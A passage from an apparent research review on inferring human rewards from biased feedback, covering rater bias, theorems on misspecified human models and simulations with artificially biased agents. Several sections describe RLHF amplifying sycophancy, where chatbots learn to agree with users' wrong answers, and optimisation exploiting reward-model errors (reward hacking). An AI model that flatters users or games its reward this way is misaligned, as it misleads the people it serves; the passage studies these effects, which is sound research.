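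Comparisons also cannot separate a bias that everyone shares from real quality. If assertive answers are worth 0.5 more than hedged ones and raters are unbiased, the votes look the same as if both kinds were equally good and every rater overrated assertiveness by 0.5. Ferrara and colleagues prove this more generally. The votes can show how much more one rater favours a feature than another does, but not the average bias, which a developer needs to correct the chatbot. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the average bias from a small set of judgments by people known to be unbiased.

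A single average bias would not describe every rater, either. In an experiment with 60 simulated raters, Ferrara and colleagues made a third of them lean against a feature that the group favoured on average. A model with one bias estimate for all raters predicted that minority's votes no better than chance. A model with a separate estimate for each rater predicted about 70% of those votes correctly, close to the best possible result.

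Even unbiased comparisons bring diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that the most a system can gain from noisy but unbiased comparisons grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that limit by only about 40%. A few reliable measurements of the bias may therefore help more than many additional comparisons. Working out how much damage a given mistake can do requires published theorems on wrong models of the person.

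### Why optimisation seeks out overestimates

The highest score among several options tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes it in experiments that compare treatments, but it also applies to a chatbot's answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each score is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The scores are right on average, but the top score is too high in three cases out of four. With ten such answers, the top score is almost certain to be too high.

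A systematic bias makes this worse because it favours the same kind of answer every time. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, optimisation multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(lead in reward / strength of the penalty)

Suppose the chatbot starts by giving the assertive and hedged answers to the easy question equally often, and the penalty strength is 0.2. The average true value of its answers is then 0.80. The table shows what happens when developers optimise the chatbot against different scores.

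| Scores | Lead of the assertive answer | Share of assertive answers afterwards | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | +0.4 | 88% | 0.95 |
| Raters' scores | −0.1 | 38% | 0.75 |
| Raters' scores after the wrong correction | −0.6 | 5% | 0.62 |

Optimising the chatbot against the raters' scores makes it slightly worse than it was at the start. When the scores are corrected in the wrong direction, it almost never gives the better answer.

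Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the direction of such an effect can vary between questions. They gave reward models factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, along with 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where the scores favoured it and less common on the others.

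Shapira and colleagues derive two penalties for agreement. One is zero wherever optimisation would not increase agreement. The other is simpler and is the same for all questions where the user is wrong. Both depend on identifying those questions. If the same penalty were applied when users are right, it would push the chatbot toward contradicting them.

The average score can also be a poor guide under strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing replies score lower on average. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues extend, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation continued. One reason, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), is that optimisation can move a chatbot toward the kinds of answer that the reward model scores least reliably.

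A correction can therefore reduce the average error and still lead to worse behaviour. Suppose a developer learns that raters usually underrate short replies by 10 points, and adds 10 to all of them. A chatbot then picks the highest-scoring of eleven replies to one question. The only long reply is worth 60, and raters score it correctly. Nine short replies are worth 50, but raters give them 40. The last short reply is glib and worth only 45, but raters give it 55. Before the correction, the chatbot picks the long reply. Adding 10 points corrects the scores of the nine good short replies but raises the glib one to 65. The mean squared error for the short replies falls from 100 to 40, but the chatbot now picks the glib reply, which is the worst of the eleven.

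## Theorems on learning rewards from a wrong model of the person

In the worked examples, the raters' biases and the true values of the answers were known. A system that learns from real people has only their behaviour to learn from, and its model of how their preferences produce that behaviour will be partly wrong. Several theorems describe how much harm this error can do.

### Why behaviour cannot separate values from biases

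Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a planner. The reward represents what the person wants. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. It contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer already knows the whole policy and only has to work out which planner and reward produced it.

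Even this is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward is compatible with any policy. For every policy, there is a planner that returns it whatever the reward. Someone who buys an apple every morning may love apples, or may hate them and have a planner that buys apples regardless.

That planner is contrived, but a sensible one also has a rival that fits equally well. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward as its opposite:

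(−p)(R) = p(−R)

Negating both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, because the minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Suppose a commuter always takes a 20-minute road instead of a 35-minute one. She may want to arrive early and be good at choosing roads, or she may want to arrive late and always choose the worst road for that purpose. Both explanations predict the same choices, even between roads she has never seen, but an assistant that accepted the second would send her down the slower road.

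More observation does not help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, notes that data never change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. An observer who starts out thinking the first account is 1,000 times as likely as the second will still think so after watching a million commutes.

When two theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the sensible account and its negative are about equally simple. Some empty accounts are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves as observed, or that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. A program for either needs little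 more than a description of the behaviour, while a sensible account also has to specify the person's biases, such as how far an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for wine or chocolate.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right account is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which basic operations such as negation are short. They argue that the sensible account is more complex than the empty ones, but do not prove it.

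The solution is to add normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that people usually choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the commuter who reliably defeats her own purposes. People must share such assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

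Looking inside the person's head would not remove the need for assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's confidence, but we would still have to know which of its parts represented the cards.

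Experiments on bias rely on normative assumptions too. Moore and Healy could tell which way people misjudged their quiz scores only because they knew the scores and could assume that people were trying to be accurate. A developer who has only a rater's choices doesn't know the true quality of the answers and can't be certain what the rater was trying to do.

### Plausible assumptions that mislead

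Assuming that people are roughly rational rules out the strangest explanations of their behavior but still allows serious mistakes. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk rather than a coffee.

Steinhardt and Evans's main example is procrastination. A person has nine days to do a tedious task and finishes it on the last day. Someone who weighed costs and benefits consistently would do it on the first day or never. They gave these choices to a model that assumes optimal behaviour plus random noise. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. Once the person did it, the model treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate of how much the person cared returned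 to roughly where it had started.

A second model allowed for the person giving extra weight to the present, and estimated the strength of this bias along with the reward. It never assigned a high probability to the person not caring. But it fixed the direction of the bias, because it excluded the possibility that someone might give the present too little weight.

A system can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A system that infers the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about the plan would make it less accurate than the first. A developer who chose the more accurate system would then get the one that was wrong about what the person wanted.

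### Which errors leave the inferred reward usable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. In their set-up, a system assumes one model of the person, while the person follows another. With unlimited data, the system learns a reward under which its own model would produce the observed behaviour. They judge this reward by two criteria. The weaker requires it to make the same policies optimal as the true reward does, and the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

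A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error by either standard. The Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to many options, meets the weaker standard if the person takes each action at least sometimes and, in every situation, takes the best actions most often. It meets the stricter standard only if the error is confined to β.

Suppose a canteen serves three lunches, worth 3, 2 and 0 to a customer, who chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. A Boltzmann model fitted to her choices correctly ranks the first lunch highest, but it also ranks the third above the second. When the first runs out, a system that relies on that ranking will serve her the worst lunch.

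A bias in either direction therefore leaves the best option identifiable, as long as the bias doesn't make a worse option more popular. A fixed correction can lead to the wrong option even then, because the corrected model no longer ranks the most popular option first.

None of the standard models tolerates a mistake about how actions lead to outcomes or about the person's discount factor, the number that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Both kinds of mistake are likely when people are biased. Someone who overestimates or underestimates their control over events plans for a world that differs from the real one. A system that assumes this person sees the world accurately loses the guarantee.

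Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a roughly correct reward. In their first paper, they had expected the reward to be roughly correct in this case. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. If the discount factor is wrong at all, the difference between the learned and true rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they consider very large.

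The reason is that a reward can contain terms that cancel out. If a person's discount factor is 0.95, a reward that adds 950 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 when the person leaves one step later is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0, so it has no effect on what the person does. With a discount factor of 0.96, the same terms are worth −10. These terms can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can outweigh everything the person cares about. This matters even if nobody believes the reward contains such terms, because behaviour alone does not rule them out.

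Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter just as much. If one answer leads another by 0.01, people with β = 1 choose it 50.25% of the time, and if it trails by 0.01, they choose it 49.75% of the time. Almost identical choice rates can therefore come from opposite rankings. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee a good result after such small errors. These errors can matter even when the person hardly cares which answer they get, because a system that simply maximises reward behaves the same way whether the lead is 0.01 or 10.

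These are worst cases, and knowing more about the reward can rule some of them out. For example, if the person cares about only one event, rewards for different events can't cancel out.

### Rewards that fail in a new setting

Some ambiguity about the reward remains even when the model of the person is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that data from a Boltzmann-rational person determine how the reward ranks all policies in the setting where the system observed the person, so the ambiguity does no harm there. Data from a perfectly rational person usually determine only which policies are best.

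The ambiguity becomes a problem when the system uses the reward somewhere else. Suppose a person values a day trip at 5, and half of such trips have sun and half have rain. A value of 10 for sun and 0 for rain would explain this, but so would 0 for sun and 10 for rain. The two rewards agree as long as sun and rain are equally likely. For a new destination with sun 60% of the time, the first gives a value of 6 and the second gives 4.

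Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to outcomes, rewards that fit the original behaviour can rank policies in opposite orders. A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. So the guarantees for the original setting do not carry over, even to an almost identical one.

### Two theorems about small errors

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove two theorems about whether improving the model of the person at least reduces the error in the reward, one discouraging and one encouraging. Both measure the model's error by its divergence from the person's real behaviour. This divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to the probability the model gave it, averaged over what the person really does. It is zero if the model matches the behaviour.

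The discouraging theorem applies to problems where actions vary continuously, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model and for whom each demonstrated action is the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible.

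In the paper's example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1. Their reward depends on a number θ, also between 0 and 1, and a low θ means they prefer low settings. This person's θ is close to 0, but they vastly overvalue a narrow band of settings next to 1. If the only demonstration falls in that band, a system that does not account for this bias infers that θ is close to 1. The band can be so narrow that the bias hardly changes the person's overall behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to sit exactly where the demonstrations fall.

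The encouraging theorem averages over the sets of demonstrations the person might give. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

where c measures how sharply the probability of a choice responds to changes in the reward. The theorem assumes that a correct model would have identified the true reward, so it concerns only the error that comes from using the wrong one.

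The bound follows from how well the assumed model fits unlimited data under each possible reward. The system picks the reward that fits best. If the plot of fit against reward curves downward by at least c everywhere, a reward at distance d from the learned one fits worse by at least (c/2) × d². The true reward fits worse than the learned one by at most the divergence, so the squared distance between them is at most 2/c times the divergence. Hong and colleagues impose the curvature condition on both the person's behaviour and the assumed model, though this argument needs it only for the assumed model.

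### When a sign reversal breaks the condition

Strong log-concavity means that the logarithm of a choice's probability, plotted against the reward parameter, bends downward everywhere by at least a minimum amount. The curve can have only one peak, so once a choice starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it cannot become more likely again. In an example from Hong and colleagues, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should never switch to vanilla because chocolate became more rewarding.

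Natural behaviour can violate this. In a small navigation problem in the paper, going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. It is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. Seeing someone go up therefore suggests that θ is low or high, without showing which.

Comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model meet the condition as long as the leads are limited. With β = 1, the curvature is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing the first answer. The curvature is 0.25 at even odds, 0.10 at a lead of 2 and less than 0.01 at a lead of 5. When nearly everyone picks the same answer, the votes give little information about the size of its lead, and the bound becomes very loose.

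A bias that changes sign between questions does not violate the condition. Suppose raters overrate assertive answers by 0.5 on hard questions and underrate them by 0.5 on easy ones. On any one question, the bias adds a constant to the log odds of the choice, which shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape.

A bias whose sign depends on the reward can break the condition but does not always do so. If raters judge every lead to be half its true size, their bias is −1 when the lead is +2 and +1 when the lead is −2. A larger true lead still produces a larger judged lead, so the curve keeps a single peak. Near even odds, the curvature is a quarter of what it would be without the bias, which makes the bound four times as high for the same divergence.

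The condition fails if the bias reverses so abruptly that judgments fall as the reward rises. For example, raters might add 0.5 to any lead below 1 and subtract 0.5 from any lead above 1. They would then judge leads of 0.7 and 1.7 both as 1.2, and pick the better answer 77% of the time in either case. Even a developer who models this reversal perfectly cannot tell from the votes whether the true lead is 0.7 or 1.7.

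### What a correction in the wrong direction does to the bound

When choices are close to evenly split, the divergence is about one-eighth of the squared error in the log odds. A full correction with the wrong sign doubles that error, so the divergence, and therefore the bound, is about four times as large as with no correction.

Suppose an assertive and a hedged answer are equally good, but raters mark the assertive one down by 0.5 in log odds, so 38% of them pick it. The table compares three models a developer might use. It uses c = 0.15, which holds if the log odds stay between −1.5 and 1.5.

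| Model of the raters | Predicted share for the assertive answer | Divergence | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 0.030 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Overrate it by 0.5 (wrong sign) | 62% | 0.122 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Underrate it by 0.5 (right sign) | 38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predicted shares are for answers that are truly equal. The actual error also quadruples here, but this does not follow from the theorem, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

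When a bias reverses direction, the error can disappear while the bound stays the same. Suppose raters mark assertive answers down by 0.5 on half the questions and up by 0.5 on the other half, and the developer estimates a single value for assertiveness across all of them. The model that assumes no bias has the same divergence as before, so the bound is still 0.41, but the estimate is exactly right because the two biases cancel. If the developer instead assumes that raters overrate assertive answers by 0.5 on every question, the estimate is too low by 0.5, even though the correction has the right sign for half the questions.

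### How much reassurance the bound offers

Skalse and Abate object that the theorem's measure of error treats leads of 0.01 and −0.01 as almost the same, although they rank the answers in opposite orders. They add that the theorem assumes only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and they call its log-concavity assumption "rather opaque". Hong and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards may fit best and that better measures of error exist. They also warn that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing. In their experiments, better models of the person produced more accurate rewards.

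Two results about errors in the discount factor seem to conflict, but both can be true. Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most proportional to the error, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that any error can be disastrous. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which excludes the reward terms that cancel out.

Hong and colleagues' guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. With four actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, their formula guarantees only that the divergence is at most 40. A model that gives all four actions equal probability has a divergence of at most 1.4.

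Discount factors matter less when raters compare two finished answers, since each comparison is a single choice with no later steps to plan.

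## Simulations with artificially biased people

The theorems on wrong models of the person mostly describe worst cases. To measure how much harm a wrong model usually does, a researcher has to compare the reward a system infers with the person's true reward, which is unknown for real people. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that asking people what they want doesn't solve this, because the experimenter would need a theory of how biased the answers are. Experimenters also can't choose which biases a participant has.

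A simulated person is a program with a known reward and a known bias. Researchers let it act, pass only its behaviour to the learning system, and compare the reward the system infers with the one they wrote. The drawback is that the program makes only the mistakes the researchers thought to include.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulated people walking to lunch. One of them, Alice, sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. In the model, a reward that is d steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + k × d, where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, and the full value is 10 for a doughnut and 16 for lunch at the café. When the doughnut is three steps away and the café five, they are worth 2.5 and 2.7, so Alice heads for the café. At the door of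 the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, two steps further on, only 5.3.

Evans and colleagues' system considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how likely each is given the person's route, so more than one explanation can remain plausible. For example, someone who takes a long route to the café past a closed noodle shop may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

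In another test, a person ate doughnuts at two lunches and went to the café for a third. The system gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. A version that left out impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split and is weak evidence that the system infers preferences as people do.

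### Biases as changes to the planning equation

Chan and colleagues tested a wider range of biases. They started from the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning ahead:

value of a situation = the highest average, over the available actions, of (reward now + γ × value of the next situation)

Here γ is the discount factor. Changing one part of the equation at a time gives eight kinds of biased person.

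| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the highest | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy |
| Chances of each outcome | Differences between chances grow or shrink | Overestimates or underestimates control |
| Chances of each outcome | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely | Optimist or pessimist |
| Reward | Losses count for more or less than gains | Loss averse or loss tolerant |
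| Adding up rewards | Mainly the highest reward counts | Cares about peaks |
| Future rewards | Later rewards count for less, in three versions | Impatient |

They put these people in 20 randomly generated environments. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two states with random probabilities. Leaving any of three states gave a reward. Each of these three rewards could take four values, so there were 64 possible combinations. The learning system observed 3, 15 or 30 steps and then calculated the probability of each combination.

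Chan and colleagues scored the system by its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Lower scores are better. A system that gave the true reward a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that considered all 64 rewards equally likely would score 4.16. A system that was confident in a wrong reward and gave the true one only 0.1% would score 6.91, which is worse than if it had considered them all equally likely.

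When the system treated biased people as merely noisy, its log loss could be higher than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one example, an impatient person walks to a nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to see a more distant one. The system models the person as having seen both, so it infers that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one.

In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength still gave better results than assuming noise. So did confusing two versions of impatience, one in which people discount the future steeply and one in which they look only a few steps ahead. But both versions make people favour the near future, so this result provides little evidence about what happens when the system gets the direction of a bias wrong.

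### Mistaking a pessimist for an optimist

The optimism bias could be used to test corrections in the wrong direction, because its strength ω can be positive or negative. A simulated person multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(ω × value of the outcome), then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. If a prize is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, a person with ω = 1 sees an even chance of winning as 73%, and a person with ω = −1 sees it as 27%. Chan and colleagues plotted the log loss against the strength of bias the system assumed, but did not report what happens when ω has the wrong sign. Their finding that an approximate model is often good enough therefore does not show that a correction in the wrong direction is safe.

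Correcting for a bias in the wrong direction can produce a larger error than assuming no bias. Suppose a pessimist with ω = −0.5 has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1. She sees the chance as 38%, so she would exchange the gamble for a certain 0.38. A system that assumes no bias infers that the prize is worth 0.76 to her. One that assumes she is an optimist with ω = +0.5 infers 0.65, which increases the error from 0.24 to 0.35.

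Even with the right sign for ω, the system can't work out the prize's value, no matter how much data it has on this one choice. With ω = −0.5, her choice fits a prize worth 1 or one worth about 5, because this kind of pessimist thinks better prizes are less likely. She would give the larger prize a chance of only 8%, which makes the gamble worth about the same to her. As the prize improves, the value she places on the gamble first rises and then falls.

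### When biased behaviour is more informative

Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative. When the system knew the exact type and strength of the bias, every type except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one setting that gave better results than perfect rationality. A rational person often makes the same choice under different preferences. For example, someone who always picks the better of two answers will pick it whether it is better by 1 point or 2. A noisy person with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so how often they pick it reveals the size of the difference.

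A similar effect appeared in a driving simulator, where a driver wanted to change lanes and might care more or less about speed. There were four possible rewards, so a system that learned nothing would have a log loss of 1.39. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the log loss was 1.38. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69.

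A system that only tries to remove a bias therefore loses information. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it, which nobody has for real people.

### Learning the bias from examples

Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn the bias from data. They simulated six kinds of planner on 14-by-14 grids, each with and without random errors. One was optimal, and the others were impatient, overconfident or underconfident. An overconfident planner overestimates the chance of a move's most likely result and takes risky short cuts. An underconfident planner makes long detours around dangers it would probably never have met.

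The system had 8,000 examples of each planner's behaviour. In one version, it was given the rewards for 7,000 of them and used these to train a neural network to plan the way that planner did. It then searched for rewards that would make the network reproduce the behaviour in the other 1,000. In a second version, the system was given none of the rewards. It first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

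Shah and colleagues measured what percentage of the maximum reward perfect planning with the inferred reward would earn. The average was 67% when the system assumed people were optimal and 80% when it assumed they were noisy but unbiased. Learning the bias raised the average to 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when none were.

The neural network also lowered performance, because it was an imperfect planner. For an optimal person without random errors, a system with an exact planner reached 98%, compared with about 87% for the version that learned from known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. When the second version skipped the initial training on optimal behaviour, its average fell to 3%. The system could then explain the behaviour as a failed attempt to get the opposite of what the person wanted, the ambiguity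 that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

The results for the two kinds of misplaced confidence show that direction matters.

| Assumption about the person | Overconfident | Underconfident | Overconfident and noisy | Underconfident and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.5% | 88.0% | 7.0% | 86.7% |
| Noisy but unbiased | 70.7% | 74.7% | 84.1% | 91.3% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 82.1% | 86.7% | 79.2% | 91.2% |
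| Learned, no rewards known | 86.7% | 88.5% | 86.3% | 92.4% |

All four methods did better with underconfident people, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. Assuming that people were optimal did no harm when they were noisy and underconfident, but it led to very poor results when they were noisy and overconfident. However, the system learned from one kind of person at a time. Shah and colleagues did not train it on overconfident people and then test it on underconfident ones.

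### A successor that skips the planner

More recent work has removed much of the performance loss from learning biases. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without first learning how the person plans. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. The earlier disappointing result was therefore probably due to the method, not to a basic limit on learning biases from examples.

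The researchers also tested the method on a simulated robot arm. Some demonstrators reached for the wrong place on purpose, and the most extreme reached for the mirror image of the goal. This did little harm, because the network's training data included other mirrored demonstrations paired with their true goals, so it could learn to reverse them. Random errors did more damage. A consistent bias can be easier to correct than noise, even when its direction is completely wrong, as long as the system has examples to learn it from.

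The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way during training and use. If a network learned from mirrored demonstrations and was then used with someone who reached for the real goal, it would infer a goal on the opposite side. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the network learns the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour. If half the people were mirrored in both training and use, and their movements didn't show which half, the network would therefore treat the two places as equally good. If the movements showed who was mirrored, the network could learn to correct only for those people.

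All this requires many tasks with known rewards. For most of the robot experiments, the researchers used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 measurements of the reward. This much data is easy to collect in a simulator but hard to collect from real people, and Schwarzer and colleagues say that estimating rewards from weaker evidence is an open problem.

### Fitting the rationality parameter to biased people

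Another option is to estimate how far to trust the person's behaviour, without modelling the bias. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this by fitting the rationality parameter β. They told a simulated person which reward to pursue, observed the person's behaviour, and chose the β that made that behaviour most likely. They then used that β to infer unknown rewards from the same person's behaviour.

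The simulated people moved around a grid of coloured squares, and the system had to work out how much each colour was worth to them. Fitting β helped when people were impatient or cared mainly about peaks. A regret of 0 is as good as knowing the true reward, and 1 is no better than acting at random. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with β fixed at 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases.

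For optimists and pessimists, fitting β led to about as much regret as using the default value, and regret rose as the bias grew in either direction. One reason is that the best β for an optimist depended on the reward they were pursuing, so a value fitted to one reward did not suit another. When the bias was very strong, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally badly, so the true one could not be identified.

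Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison. Fitting a low β to a whole person instead makes the system give less weight to all of that person's choices, whichever way they are wrong, and leaves the bias in place.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose a person chooses an option that is 1 point worse than the alternative. If the system assumes β = 1, this choice has a 27% probability under the true reward. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so a single mistake almost rules out the true reward. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the system assumes.

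The earlier point that a wrong β only rescales the rewards holds when their overall size can vary. Ghosal and colleagues gave all the candidate rewards the same overall size, so the system could not shrink every reward to compensate for a β that was too high, and the error affected which reward it chose.

In another test of the method, seven people had to demonstrate routes using slippery controls. Fitting β improved the inferences from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons between two finished routes, since the participants rarely chose the worse one. The study is small, but it suggests that the same person may need a different β for each type of feedback.

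### Grid worlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether more accurate models of the person lead to more accurate inferred rewards, as their encouraging theorem predicts. They began with three grid worlds where a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a better one. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some of these people underestimated this risk, and others gave the future too little weight. The system tried to infer the value of the distant square, assuming the people had neither bias.

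The error in the inferred value grew with the bias, without sudden jumps. It followed the divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour more closely than it followed the size of the bias. The same misjudgment of risk did the most harm in the grid where it changed people's behaviour the most.

The second task was a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the system has to infer where the pad is. Hong and colleagues simulated players who misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and players who had not finished learning the game. The results were similar.

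The researchers then collected games from ten real people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A system that assumed near-perfect play would therefore mistake some crashes for successful landings nearer the middle. The researchers gradually changed the system's model of the player from near-perfect play to the imitation of the human players, and the error in the inferred position fell.

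This is good evidence that a partial correction in the right direction helps, even with real people. But every model they tested lay between no correction and the right one, so none corrected too far or in the wrong direction. They also combined the ten players' games into a single imitation. If one player had consistently landed too far to the left and another too far to the right, the imitation would have mixed their opposite errors.

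### Errors that cancel on average

A system can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

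Freedman and colleagues proved that errors about which options a person considered can be harmless on average. This happens when the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and when the robot is as likely to imagine too many options as too few. Each harmful error then has an equally likely opposite that helps by the same amount. Individual errors can still do harm. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot thought the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided all the lava. The robot badly misjudged how much the person minded the lava. In the worst cases, a robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

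### A person whose bias changes direction

None of these studies gives a simulated person a bias that reverses direction depending on the situation. The simulated people differ from one another, but each keeps the same bias throughout. For example, Shah and colleagues simulated some planners who were overconfident and others who were underconfident, and Ferrara and colleagues simulated raters who disagreed with one another about a feature of the answers.

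Newer studies come closer to simulating a bias whose direction depends on the task, but they don't fully do so. *ABC-Align* (2026) tests a biased teacher that judges pairs of options by 20 features. The direction of the teacher's bias is drawn at random once per trial, so it stays the same within a trial. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) includes a bias that changes during training, but it depends on the state of the system being trained, not on the task a person faces. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume that stress pushes raters' judgments in a consistent direction within a class of prompts, which leaves open whether the direction differs between classes.

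*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* does allow a bias to change direction over time. In one of its models, a person chooses according to an estimate of the reward that improves with experience. The total error must grow more slowly than the number of choices, but the errors can go in either direction, so someone could overrate thrillers in January and underrate them in March. The paper proves that a system can still recover the reward by counting how often the person makes each choice, because the early errors matter less and less. This would not work for a bias that never fades, such as underestimating one's score on every easy quiz.

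One of the biases that Chan and colleagues simulate also reverses direction, although they do not describe it that way. To make people misjudge their control over events, they raise each probability to the power n and rescale the results. With two possible outcomes and n below 1, this pulls the probabilities toward 50%. If n = 0.5, a 20% chance of success seems like 33%, and an 80% chance seems like 67%, so the same person is overconfident about hard tasks and underconfident about easy ones. When the system knew the bias exactly and saw 30 steps, n = 0.1, which pulls probabilities even closer to 50%, gave the second-best results of all the types tested, so a reversal does not necessarily prevent a system from learning what someone wants if its model includes the reversal.

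The outcome is different if the bias in the model has a fixed direction. Suppose a prize is worth 10 to this person, and a system infers its value from the effort they will make for a chance of winning it. If they believe the chance is 33%, they will make an effort worth 3.3, and if they believe it is 67%, an effort worth 6.7. A developer who studies only hard tasks finds that people judge the odds of success to be twice the true odds, while one who studies only easy tasks finds that they judge them to be half. The table gives the value each developer would infer for the prize.

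| Model of the person | Hard task (20% chance) | Easy task (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Always doubles the odds | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| Always halves the odds | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| Compresses the odds | 10.0 | 10.0 |

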